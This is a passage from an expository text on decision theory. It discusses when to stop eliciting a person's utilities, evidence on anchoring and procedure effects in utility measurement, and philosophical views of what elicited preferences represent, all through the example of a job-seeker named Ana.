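The analyst can ask further questions to tell the repairs in the table apart. If Ana would rather have the 70% chance of research than the museum, only lowering the museum's utility fits her answer. If she would rather have the museum, the analyst can offer her a choice between teaching for certain and a 55% chance of research, with sales otherwise. She should take teaching if its utility is really 0.6, and the gamble if it is still 0.5 and the civil service was the job she had overrated.

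## When to stop asking, and what each stopping point shows

An analyst can always think of another question for Ana. The reason the questioning ends affects what the analyst can conclude from her answers.

### Answers that cannot disagree

Ana's first three answers could not conflict, because with research at 1 and sales at 0 there were only three utilities left to find. Even if she had answered the three standard gambles at random, some utility function would have fitted her answers. In general, it takes n − 2 answers to place n outcomes on the scale, so an analyst who places twenty jobs with eighteen answers has not tested the person's consistency.

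An analyst can easily work out how strict a test a redundant question provides. Ana's scale implies that a coin flip between the museum and the civil service is as good as a 50% chance of research, with sales otherwise. Suppose the analyst asks her what chance of research would be as good as the flip, and accepts any answer from 45% to 55%. Someone who names a percentage at random will pass one time in ten, and will pass two such questions one time in a hundred. But if the analyst repeats the question until the answer is acceptable, the random answerer has a 65% chance of passing within ten tries. An analyst who stops when the answers agree should therefore report how many times they asked, and treat only the first answers as a test.

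Here are the usual reasons for stopping, with what each allows the analyst to conclude:

| Why the questioning ends | What the analyst can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Ana is tired, the budget has run out, or someone has already made the decision | Whatever her answers so far imply, and nothing more |
| Her answers settle the decision at hand | Which option she should take, if she meant those answers |
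| The remaining range is narrow enough | Where this way of searching ends up |
| She likes the result | That she accepts this recommendation |
| Her answers are consistent | That a utility function fits them, as far as the redundant questions could tell |
| Her answers survive further reflection | That she stands by them against the objections she has considered |

### When the answers settle the decision

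One question can settle Ana's choice between the museum and the gamble with a 70% chance of research. A new analyst, who knows only which jobs she likes best and least, asks whether the museum is at least as good as a 75% chance of research, with sales otherwise. She says yes, so the museum's utility is at least 0.75. That is higher than the gamble's utility of 0.7, so she should take the museum.

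The analyst still doesn't know whether the museum is at 0.75 or 0.95, or where teaching and the civil service are, but none of this could change the advice. The advice requires only that Ana prefers a 75% chance of research to a 70% chance and that her preferences are transitive. It doesn't depend on expected utility theory, so it would be just as good for the cautious version of Ana.

The conclusion depends entirely on one answer. If she misread the question, none of her other answers would reveal the mistake, so it would be sensible to ask again in a different form before she turns down the gamble.

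A badly chosen question can also make a decision look settled when it isn't. Dennis and Healey (2005), in *A Survey of Preference Elicitation*, describe a traveller who wants to spend at most $300 on flights to New York and back. A booking system asks for the most he will pay for the outward flight. He splits his budget in half and says $150, so the system rules out a $200 flight that he could have combined with a $75 flight home. He answered honestly, but the system had asked about the price of one flight, which was only a means to his goal of keeping the total within $300.

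### Choosing each question by what it is worth

In adaptive elicitation, the analyst uses the answers so far to choose the next question. One way is to pick the question with the highest expected value of information, which is how much the analyst expects the answer to improve the decision.

Say the analyst has asked Ana nothing yet, and treats every utility for the museum between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average is 0.5, so the analyst would recommend the 70% gamble, which is worth 0.7. Now consider the question about a 75% chance of research. There is one chance in four that Ana will find the museum at least as good. In that case, its utility averages 0.875, and the analyst will recommend it. Otherwise the analyst will stay with the gamble. With the question, the expected utility of the decision is

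1/4 × 0.875 + 3/4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.744.

The question is therefore worth about 0.044, as much to Ana as raising her chance of getting research instead of sales by 4.4 percentage points. The same calculation gives the value of other questions:

| Question | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Is the museum as good as a 30% chance of research? | 0 |
| Is the museum as good as a 50% chance of research? | 0.025 |
| Is the museum as good as a 70% chance of research? | 0.045 |
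| Is the museum as good as a 75% chance of research? | 0.044 |
| Any question about teaching alone | 0 |

The question about a 30% chance would narrow the range, but on its own it has no value because the analyst would recommend the gamble after either answer. The most valuable question is which option Ana would choose in the actual decision, so she hardly needs an analyst for a choice like this. The method is more useful when there are too many options to compare directly, or when someone else has to choose for her.

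The analyst stops when no question is worth the time and irritation it would cause. Urszula Chajewska and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2000, in which questioning ends once the expected loss from acting on the current recommendation is small enough. The calculation needs probabilities for Ana's possible utilities, and the analyst, not Ana, assumed that they were all equally likely.

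Minimax regret avoids those probabilities. For each option, the analyst works out the most utility Ana could lose by taking it, given everything she has said, and recommends the option for which this figure is smallest. Craig Boutilier and colleagues have developed ways to choose questions that bring the figure down quickly. In Ana's case it changes like this:

| Known range for the museum | Most she could lose by taking the museum | Most she could lose by taking the gamble | Recommendation |
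| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Gamble |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Museum |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Gamble |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Museum |

In the third row the decision is still open, but the analyst could reasonably stop asking, because taking the gamble can leave Ana at most 0.05 worse off. The analyst can promise her this without guessing which utilities are likely, but this approach gives an unlikely possibility as much weight as a likely one.

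The recommendation in the table switches back and forth as the range narrows, which matters if the person may leave at any moment. Aaronson, Stolze and Ströbel (2002), in *Numeric Estimation of Partial Utility Models for Automated Preference Interviewing*, studied this problem for online shops, where customers often abandon preference interviews. Many systems estimate a product's utility as the average of the values still possible, and this estimate can get worse as answers come in. Suppose a shopper's true utility for a computer is 0.45. Before any answers, the estimate is 0.5. If an answer then shows that the utility is below 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.25.

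Aaronson and colleagues proposed showing the shopper the lowest utility consistent with her answers. This figure starts at 0 and can only rise towards the true value, so she can read it as the least satisfaction the computer would give her. But ranking products by this figure favours those whose strong points happened to come up early in the interview.

Adaptive methods skip any question whose answer Ana's earlier answers already imply, because asking it has no value of information and can't reduce her possible regret. (Repeating a question can be worthwhile if the analyst's model allows for mistaken answers.) Either answer to each remaining question fits everything she has said before, so she could toss a coin for each reply and still finish with a consistent record. To test her consistency, the analyst therefore has to add redundant questions on purpose.

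### When people are tired

An elicitation that stops because an hour is up may leave some questions unanswered. Tiredness can also affect the answers people give before they stop, as it seems to have done in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

Some ways of questioning give people a reason to end the questions early. Health researchers often value illnesses with the time trade-off, which finds how many healthy years a person considers as good as, say, ten years with the illness. If the number is seven, the illness has a value of 0.7. In titration, the researcher changes the number of healthy years by one step at a time until the person finds the two lives equally good. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) point out in *Time trade-off* that the number of questions then depends on the answers, and that people may notice this and answer so as to finish sooner. If they do, the researcher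 records a point of indifference even though the person only wanted to finish. Repeatedly halving the range removes this incentive because it takes the same number of questions for everyone.

The order of the questions matters too. If Ana puts off the comparisons she finds hardest and then runs out of time, the missing answers are the ones most likely to have exposed a conflict.

### A narrow range can be in the wrong place

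An analyst may plan to stop once they have narrowed the museum's utility to a range of 0.02. The width of that range measures only how finely the analyst has searched, and another search might end with a different range.

Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998), in *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, tested this in a randomised trial. Healthy volunteers valued life with severe anaemia and an enlarged spleen, and life with chronic bone pain, both possible effects of the inherited disorder Gaucher's disease. Each volunteer used one of two computer programs that differed only in how they searched for the point of indifference. One used titration, and the other a "ping-pong" procedure, which jumps between high and low values as it closes in on that point.

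On average, titration gave utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher in both the time trade-off and the standard gamble. Together, the choice of procedure and the choice between those two methods changed the average utility of the same health state by as much as 0.28. The gap between procedures remained when the volunteers answered again in the second and third weeks. Lenert and colleagues found no sign that the answers were converging on a single true value, and suggested that the questioning may even create the utilities it is supposed to measure.

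A gap of 0.10 would be enough to change the advice to Ana. If titration put the museum between 0.74 and 0.76, and ping-pong put it between 0.64 and 0.66, both analysts could report a narrow range, but one would recommend the museum and the other the 70% gamble. It would be better to run both searches and treat everything from 0.64 to 0.76 as possible, which would leave the decision open.

Part of the difference between procedures may come from the first offer. In *Influenced from the start*, Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016) varied only the first offer. In their main online experiment, Norwegians valued eight health states, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eleven starting points. Later offers went up or down in the same way for everyone. Moving from the lowest starting point to the highest raised the average value by 0.19. That figure leaves out people whose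 answers suggested they had misunderstood the task, such as those who rated the best state below the worst. With everyone included, the increase was 0.37.

Hurrying did not explain much of this effect. Augestad and colleagues repeated the analysis without the answers in which someone accepted the first offer as equal, and the effect fell only from 0.19 to 0.16. But they warned that people might take more care in a face-to-face interview.

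The starting point barely changed the order of the eight states or the relative distances between them. If these utilities had an arbitrary zero and unit, as Ana's do, shifting every state equally would be harmless. But health economists fix 0 at death and 1 at full health. If a high first offer raises the value of an illness from 0.6 to 0.79, the measured benefit of curing it falls from 0.4 to 0.21 for each year of life, or by about half. Comparisons between two of the illnesses are safer, since both values move together.

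Rewording a question may be enough to remove some differences between procedures. In *Influence of elicitation procedure and phrasing on health state valuations*, 156 Chinese adults with type 2 diabetes valued their own health. An open-ended question gave higher values than a series of choices, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers reworded the open-ended question. Only 33 people answered the new version, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

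If people form preferences while they answer, it may also matter whether they can change an earlier answer. *Evidence for the rapid construction of preference during utility assessments* (2002) raises this issue for computerised searches, only some of which allow it. In a search that doesn't, an early answer can rule out the value the person would have reached by the end.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

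Redundant questions may not catch this problem. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed that an arbitrary answer can be consistent with later ones.

In one experiment, 55 business students considered six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, a number unrelated to the products' value. Then they stated the most they would pay. A random draw determined which answers could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 from the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a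 cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

A second experiment included a check for consistency. At the start, 132 people at MIT heard an unpleasant high-pitched noise for 30 seconds. One group then said whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, a second group answered the same question for 50 cents, and a third group wasn't asked. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, going through the three lengths three times. After each answer, they also said whether they would listen for five cents less, and for five cents more. If these replies didn't fit the price they had named, they saw a message on the computer about the conflict and were asked to reconsider.

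The prices rose sensibly with the length of the noise, averaging 28 cents for the shortest, 49 for the middle one and 66 for the longest. But across all the noises, people who had started with 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, while those who had started with 10 cents asked for 40. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, even though people knew by then what they would be hearing.

The ratios between the prices for different lengths were about the same in each group, but the difference between the groups was more than a change of unit, because money is one of the things people were comparing. Offered 50 cents to listen to a noise of average unpleasantness, one group would typically refuse and the other accept.

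The effect also appeared when no money was involved. In another experiment, people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those whose first question mentioned three minutes.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by proposing that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of an exact one. Someone might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. She could say yes or no if asked to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. But if she says yes, she will pay more than $25 for the rare one. Her answers are consistent from then on because she remembers them, and an analyst who tested them for transitivity would find no violations.

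If this is right, the first question should matter more than later ones. To test this, researchers played people three different noises and asked about 10, then 50, then 90 cents, or the reverse. For the third noise, people who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. The first number had more influence than the latest.

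Agreement between people was no better evidence. When groups of six to eight bid against one another to be paid for listening, the bids within each group moved closer together. But bids in the groups that had started with 10 cents did not converge with bids in the groups that had started with a dollar.

Later researchers have mostly found weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the approach and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.29 between the first number and the price people named. When the number was openly random, the correlation was 0.21, which would account for only about 4% of the variation in prices. In the original six-product experiment,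 the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52.

The results varied widely between studies. The correlation was strongest, at 0.42, when the first number had some relevance to the product. This is worrying for an analyst, because people may well take the analyst's first offer as a hint about what is reasonable.

The evidence is also mixed on whether real stakes help. Li and colleagues found no clear effect of financial incentives across the studies. But Brzozowicz and Krawczyk (2022) compared real and hypothetical questions directly in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*. They found that the first number made a substantial difference only to the hypothetical questions, and most questions about careers and health have to be hypothetical.

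For an analyst, the size of the effect matters less than the fact that the answers were consistent despite it. Even a small influence at the start can decide a close case, and every later answer may then agree with that result. The best protection is to question the person again on another day, from a different starting point, and see whether the answers match.

### When the person likes the result

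Suppose the analyst recommends the museum and Ana is delighted, so they stop. If the analyst had recommended the gamble, she would have frowned and they would have gone over her answers again. With enough rounds, the elicitation will probably end with the museum whatever her earlier answers were, so those answers can't count as independent support for it.

Her delight is still evidence, because people sometimes find out what they want by noticing that a recommendation disappoints them. The analyst can ask for her reaction whichever option is recommended, and record it as one more answer. But that answer only compares the museum with the gamble. Any utility above 0.7 for the museum leads to the same recommendation, so her approval does not show that 0.75 is right, and it gives no information about teaching.

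Her answers would mean more if she still held to them after further reflection. Repeating the questions later is not enough, since the gap Lenert and colleagues found lasted for weeks. The analyst should also change the search procedure and give her the best reasons against her answers. Even then, reflection is never complete, and the students in Benjamin and colleagues' survey were still changing some of their choices weeks later.

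### When there is no exact answer to find

An analyst who stops early and reports only what Ana has said ends up with a set of utility functions. The three possible repairs of her conflict about teaching give one such set. One puts teaching at 0.6 and the museum at 0.8, and the others put teaching at 0.5 and the museum at 0.65 or 0.75. All three rank an 85% chance of research above the museum, but only the one with the museum at 0.65 ranks a 70% chance above it.

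A set of functions can hold more information than a list of ranges. In each of the three functions, a coin flip between research and teaching is at least as good as the museum. Reporting only that teaching is between 0.5 and 0.6 and the museum between 0.65 and 0.8 would lose this, because those ranges also allow teaching at 0.5 and the museum at 0.8, which would make the museum better than the coin flip.

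So far the set describes what the analyst doesn't know. But Ana's preferences may themselves be incomplete, in which case she has no exact utility for further questions to reveal. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dropped the completeness axiom from expected utility theory. They kept transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, and proved that preferences meeting these conditions correspond to a set of utility functions. The person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If some functions give the first lottery a higher expected utility and others give the second a higher one, the person has no preference between them but isn't indifferent either.

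The preferences determine which comparisons come out the same under every function in this set, but they don't determine the set uniquely. Changing the unit or zero of any function leaves those comparisons unchanged, and so does adding an average of two functions already in the set, because if both rank one lottery above another, their average does too.

The analyst can test whether Ana is indifferent or undecided by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose she can't choose between the museum and the 70% gamble, and the analyst adds $500 to the museum salary. If she was indifferent, she should now choose the museum. If she still can't choose, even though she would rather have the museum job with the extra $500 than without it, she was probably undecided.

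Gaps in preferences can be costly. Suppose Ana has the museum job with the extra $500. She swaps it for the gamble, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swaps the gamble for the museum job at the ordinary salary. She never took an option she liked less than the one she gave up, but she has lost $500. She can prevent this by remembering her earlier choices and sticking to them, much as people seem to have done when they priced the noises. Her later choices will then be consistent because she has a good memory and wants to avoid losses, even if she started with no preference.

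An analyst who picks one function from the set adds their own judgement, because every function in the set fits Ana's answers. If the analyst takes the middle of the range from 0.65 to 0.8, the museum has a utility of 0.725 and is better than the 70% gamble, but if they take the bottom of the range, the gamble is better. The analyst could instead tell Ana that her answers favour the museum when the chance of research is below 65% and the gamble when it is above 80%, and that she has to decide about anything in between.

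### Why stopping early is often right

Asking more questions can tire people out and may create the preferences the analyst meant to measure. If Ana has no exact view about the civil service, a long series of forced choices will still produce a precise number for it, and she may then treat that number as something she already knew about herself. If the analyst stops early, Ana stays undecided about a job she may never have to consider.

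Stopping early also usually makes the choice only slightly worse, if at all. Dennis and Healey cite research in which the right partial information led to choices nearly as good as those based on a complete set of preferences, and sometimes just as good. The new analyst needed one answer to advise Ana about the museum, and the advice required weaker assumptions than a full utility function would have. When a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, a few more questions near the point where the advice would change are more useful than a complete scale.

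Stopping once a decision is settled can cause mistakes if someone later uses the answers for a different decision. Suppose the new analyst writes "museum: 0.75" in Ana's file, and a year later a colleague has to advise her on a gamble with an 80% chance of research. The colleague would recommend the gamble over the museum. But Ana had said only that the museum was at least as good as a 75% chance, and nobody asked about 80% because her answer wouldn't have changed the earlier decision. If the analyst had written "at least 0.75; stopped because the decision was settled", the colleague would have known to ask her.

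## What the recovered numbers are taken to represent

Ana's file now lists the museum's utility as at least 0.75. Two analysts could accept that entry, and every answer behind it, and still disagree about what it describes. It might summarise what Ana chooses, how she compares the jobs in her mind, or what she would prefer if she made no mistakes. Answering the questions might also have created the preference that her answers seem to reveal. An analyst who stopped asking questions early has to choose an interpretation, because it affects how to treat the questions Ana was never asked.

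### What Ramsey and Samuelson thought they were measuring

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey used "good" to mean whatever a person desires, whether their own pleasure, someone else's or something else, and gave the word no ethical sense. For him, a utility of 0.75 for the museum would have measured how much Ana wanted the job, not whether it was worth wanting. He treated the psychology behind his method as a useful fiction that came closest to the truth in our "self-conscious or professional life".

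That fits Elliott's suggestion that the theory only has to hold for deliberate preferences. If Elliott is right, the analyst learns nothing about the preferences that matter from an answer Ana gives just to get home, and it is better to stop asking before she reaches that point. But people can deliberate without endorsing what they want. The woman who wishes she did not want cigarettes, for example, may think carefully about which brand to buy.

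In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped treating degrees of belief as psychological quantities and instead took probability to be a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. Ana's 0.25 for rain would then be the number her bets on rain must share to be consistent, rather than a measure of the strength of something in her mind. The note is about belief, but one could read her utilities in the same way. An analyst who stopped after three answers that could not conflict would then have learned very little, because the numbers would connect hardly any choices.

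Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, quotes Samuelson's opinion that nothing in his 1938 paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", except by exposing how traditional theory had confused it with consumer behaviour. After Houthakker extended the weak axiom, Samuelson said that he had always wanted a theory with the same implications as ordinal utility theory but a firmer basis in observation. Such a theory still describes only what people buy, so a shopper's receipts could fit it perfectly without showing that her purchases made her any better off.

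### Preferences as patterns in choice

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in 2008, when they defended what they called "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in their defence: that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, that two theories implying the same choices have the same content, and that a theory should ideally describe people as maximising something. If this is right, the analyst who averaged Ana's utilities and the one who took geometric means had the same theory of her. On this view, economists should also ignore the traveller's statement that Bangkok is halfway between Amsterdam and Cardiff, because it is not a choice.

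The philosophers Christopher Clarke, Kate Vredenburgh and Johanna Thoma have since defended the idea that preferences in economics are patterns in choice. On this view, "Ana prefers the museum to teaching" means that she does or would choose the museum over teaching in certain circumstances. The claim is only about "preference" as a technical term, so an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind.

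Economists' evidence is mostly people's choices, so equating preferences with choices lets them avoid a risky inference from one to the other. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) adds that economists can then leave disputes about mental processes to psychologists and apply one theory to people who make decisions in very different ways.

The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman has pointed out a difficulty that early stopping exposes. Suppose the new analyst, who asked Ana only about the museum, never asked her to compare teaching with the civil service. If a preference requires an actual choice between the two, she has no preference between them. If it requires only that she never takes the civil service when teaching is available, she prefers teaching, but by the same test she also prefers the civil service. Neither answer is believable. The analyst has to predict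 what she *would* choose, and that prediction must rest on some disposition she has now. Once the analyst attributes dispositions to Ana, this view differs less from its rivals.

### Two arguments against the pattern view

The philosopher Francesco Guala describes two men, Tony and Vincent, who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli instead of Pizza Vesuvio. Vincent prefers Pizza Bella Napoli, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, so a preference does not seem to be just a choice.

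Thoma replies that the analyst only needs to include beliefs in the description of the options. Tony chose from a list that did not include Pizza Vesuvio, so his choice reveals nothing about how he would rank it against what he chose. More generally, the analyst should describe the options as the person sees them and mention any feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. This approach admits one kind of mental state, belief, but still treats preferences as patterns in choice.

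Hausman objects that on this account Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, and nobody could tell by watching them what either man was choosing between. To find out what Tony believes, an analyst also usually needs some idea of what he wants. A further problem with the rule about features is that a feature changes Tony's choice because he cares about it, so a list of such features already describes his motives. An analyst could still compile the list without any theory of why each feature matters, by varying one feature at a time and watching what Tony chooses, but that would take far more choices than a short elicitation contains.

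The other argument is about causes. Economists often say that people choose things because they prefer them. If preferring the museum just is choosing it, this means that Ana chose the museum because she chose the museum. Defenders of the view that preferring is choosing have answered with an account of causation on which one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. On this account, one of Ana's choices might cause another. The independence axiom, for example, links her choice between research and teaching to her choice between lotteries with these jobs as prizes. But if someone jogged her arm and she ticked "teaching" instead of "research", her choice between the lotteries would not change, so whatever links the two choices is a cause of both.

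Vredenburgh's suggestion that the circumstances cause the choice is more promising. If a preference is a set of facts about what Ana would choose in various circumstances, then changing the circumstances changes the choice. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs, while Tony thinks nobody else will give, and regrets that the fair will not happen. Tony would probably give if his neighbours did. The pattern view allows for that, since it is a fact about what he would choose. But the view does not readily explain why his regret is evidence that he would give, and an analyst who has no more choices to offer him may have little other evidence.

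### Preferences as states of mind

Hausman takes preferences to be total subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations because they rank options in a way that guides choice, and comparative because, unlike a wish, they set one option against another. They are subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them, and total because they include everything that influences the choice except beliefs and which options are available. So if a promise to a friend affects which job Ana takes, it has affected her preferences.

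This view covers preferences about outcomes that nobody can choose. A voter can prefer that one candidate win even though no single voter picks the winner, and Ana can prefer that her sister be healthy. The view also allows evidence other than choices, such as what Ana says.

According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman defines a preference as the ranking a person has when she "has thought about everything she takes to bear" on the value of the options. This is a total ranking, unlike a ranking by enjoyment alone, but Hausman denies that it has to be carefully considered. Parts of it may rest on a whim, the person may not know something important, and she may abandon all of it when she thinks harder. So an analyst could recover Ana's evaluation of the museum exactly, and she might still revise it after an afternoon's thought.

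Hausman also regards complete and transitive preferences as an idealisation, which may be reasonable for a short list of familiar options. An analyst who stopped early and used a formula to fill the gaps might attribute to Ana evaluations she never made, so it is safer to treat each gap as unresolved.

Dietrich and List give another argument that preferences are real. They identify mental states at least partly by the roles those states play. Beliefs represent the world, and preferences motivate action. Nearly every theory of economic choice includes something that plays the role of a preference. Scientists normally accept that something exists if their best theories require it, which is why physicists believe in electrons even though nobody can see them directly. Dietrich and List conclude that economists should provisionally accept preferences too. Economists could still use only choices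 as evidence for theories about preferences, just as archaeologists use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived.

The argument supports preferences in general better than it supports any particular number. Almost every rival theory of choice includes preferences, but the 0.75 Ana got from coin flips depends on expected utility theory, which many people's choices do not fit. An analyst can accept that Ana really prefers the museum to teaching and still doubt that anything in her mind is three quarters of the way from sales to research.

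### Why the difference matters in practice

Dietrich and List borrow an example from Amartya Sen in which a man always takes the largest apple he can at home but chooses differently at a dinner party. When the bowl holds a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. When it holds only a medium and a small apple, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices at the party. Sen explained them by politeness, but the guest might instead be following a rule against taking the largest apple, or hoping that his hosts will admire him. These explanations can fit the same choices and still differ about what he would do if his hosts left the room. Someone who thinks a theory's content consists only of the choices it implies can tell them apart only by observing a choice on which they differ, while someone who rejects that view can also ask the guest why he chose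 as he did.

Thoma drew the opposite conclusion from a different example. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make her preferences consistent, a theorist has to rank options such as "tea before an important meeting" and "coffee on a quiet day". Hardly anyone forms attitudes toward such specific options before having a drink, so Thoma infers that preferences in decision theory are not states of mind.

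Hausman replies that choices are no better at supplying such detail. Someone who had watched a person for weeks would still be surprised when she drank tea on a quiet day because she had a sore throat. A preference could also be a complex state that responds to meetings and sore throats, even if she is never aware of most of it. We don't have to rely on ordinary ideas about desire to decide what counts as a mental state in a science of choice.

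If the analyst sees her only on quiet days, a function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observation. It correctly summarizes her choices so far, but it is false as a description of whatever in her produces them, because a meeting would change her mind. Anyone who wants to know what she values needs that description. The view of preferences as mental states suits this purpose better, although it requires evidence that the analyst may not have.

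### Preferences with the mistakes taken out

People's actual preferences may be ill-considered, so the analyst might aim at better ones. Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state of mind to choose. He wanted social decisions to rest on true preferences, but excluded antisocial ones, such as those based on envy and malice, even though someone might hold them without any factual or logical mistake. Economists now often call preferences with the errors removed purified preferences.

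Some purification is uncontroversial. People who pick an expensive electricity tariff because the pricing is confusing would rather pay less for the same electricity. But in one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, workers chose a snack to receive a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar, over a healthy one, such as an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Although their hunger when they chose was no reason to want a different snack the following week, this does not establish whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

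Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, like the student in the canteen. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and call him SuperReasoner. He knows exactly what each food would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. SuperReasoner could make up a fixed ranking if rationality were said to require one, but that ranking would not be a preference that Joe secretly has.

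They find the same gap in Savage's correction of his own choices. Savage asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, decided he would not, and switched to gamble 3. His answer was a third preference, which he happened to trust more than the other two, but his axioms could not justify that trust.

Infante and colleagues would allow an analyst to make inconsistent answers consistent for convenience, which they call regularisation. An economist whose model gives every job-seeker one address has to pick one for someone with two homes, but that choice doesn't reveal where the person really lives. Similarly, an analyst could fit an expected utility function to Ana's conflicting answers without claiming that it had been in her mind all along.

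Hausman agreed that there is no inner agent, but denied that purification needs one. He argued that if Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, we can tell that he would prefer fruit if he were rational. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply by describing Joe more fully. He values his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict about their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having only enough money for fruit. Asking him which context shows his true self does not help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

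A later defence of purification does not require an account of how an ideal reasoner would think. It draws on John Broome's idea that rationality can depend on how a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how the person formed them. Joe's purified preferences are then the ones he would have if his beliefs, intentions and preferences were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. For example, he might intend to stay healthy, believe that this requires choosing the fruit, and know that the choice is up to him, yet intend to take the cake. Intending to take the fruit instead would make him coherent.

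This account removes the need for an inner agent, but Joe could also become coherent through a different single change, giving up his intention to stay healthy. The account's defenders suggest choosing between the two changes using other evidence, such as the general fact that good health makes people's lives go better. They can do this because they treat purified preferences as evidence of a person's welfare and do not claim that welfare consists in satisfying them. But that fact is the same for everyone, so it can't show what Joe himself values, and he would have to choose between the changes himself to show that.

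Coherence is also a weak standard when the analyst stops asking questions early. Ana's first three answers are already coherent, so purifying them changes nothing. Once a fourth answer conflicts with them, even a repair that makes all four coherent might clash with attitudes the analyst never asked about.

### Preferences that the questions create

The psychologist Paul Slovic drew a more radical conclusion from experiments like the one in which students chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. He argued that people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they construct one when asked, using whatever method the question suggests. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared the possible views to a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, and the second says he calls them as they are. The third says they are nothing until he calls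 them, which corresponds to Slovic's view of preferences.

In their reply to Hausman, Infante and colleagues use the same reversals to argue against the hope of finding an unbiased way to ask people what they prefer. Choosing between two things and putting a price on each seem to involve different mental operations. Neither method is obviously biased, yet they rank some pairs of options differently. If the person had a preference before being asked, it is hard to tell which method measured it.

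The economist Charles Plott proposed instead that people discover their preferences through experience and feedback, so erratic early answers would give way to stable ones. Benjamin and colleagues' survey gives some support to both Plott and Slovic. The students removed most of their conflicts, as one would expect if they were discovering what they wanted, but they still changed some of their choices between sessions. People also built consistent prices on an arbitrary first number. This favours Slovic, because it suggests that the consistency Plott would take as a sign of discovery can arise without it.

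Few people need to construct a preference for $10 over $5, or for living over dying in pain. People are more likely to construct preferences when the options are unfamiliar, or when the comparison is close and the options differ in several ways. Ana may well have known before she met the analyst that she liked research best. She is less likely to have already thought the museum exactly as good as a coin flip between research and teaching.

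If the questions create the preference, an analyst who stops early leaves part of Ana's scale unformed. More questions might help her make up her mind well, but they wouldn't uncover a number that was already there. A preference constructed this way can still be a good guide to her values. People form many of their considered values by thinking about questions that someone else raised, and Ana could come to endorse an answer that she first worked out during the interview. But the analyst can't infer that she endorses an answer from the fact that she gave it.

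### Commitment, and values that are not preferences

Sen doubted that a single ranking could serve every purpose economists use it for. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", he contrasted sympathy with commitment. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick and you act to stop it, you are acting from sympathy, and your own welfare is involved. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act, you are acting from commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for themselves, so a function that fits their choices cannot be read as a measure of their welfare.

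Suppose Ana takes the teaching job because she promised a friend she would, although she expects to be happier in the museum. Hausman would say her total evaluation favours teaching, since it includes the promise. Sen would say her commitment overrode what was best for her. Both descriptions fit the choice, and an analyst who only wants to predict what she will do can use either. But an analyst who records a high utility for teaching has combined the value Ana places on teaching with the value she places on keeping her promise, which she can tell apart. If the friend released her from the promise, the number would be wrong, even though she might value promises and teaching as much as before.

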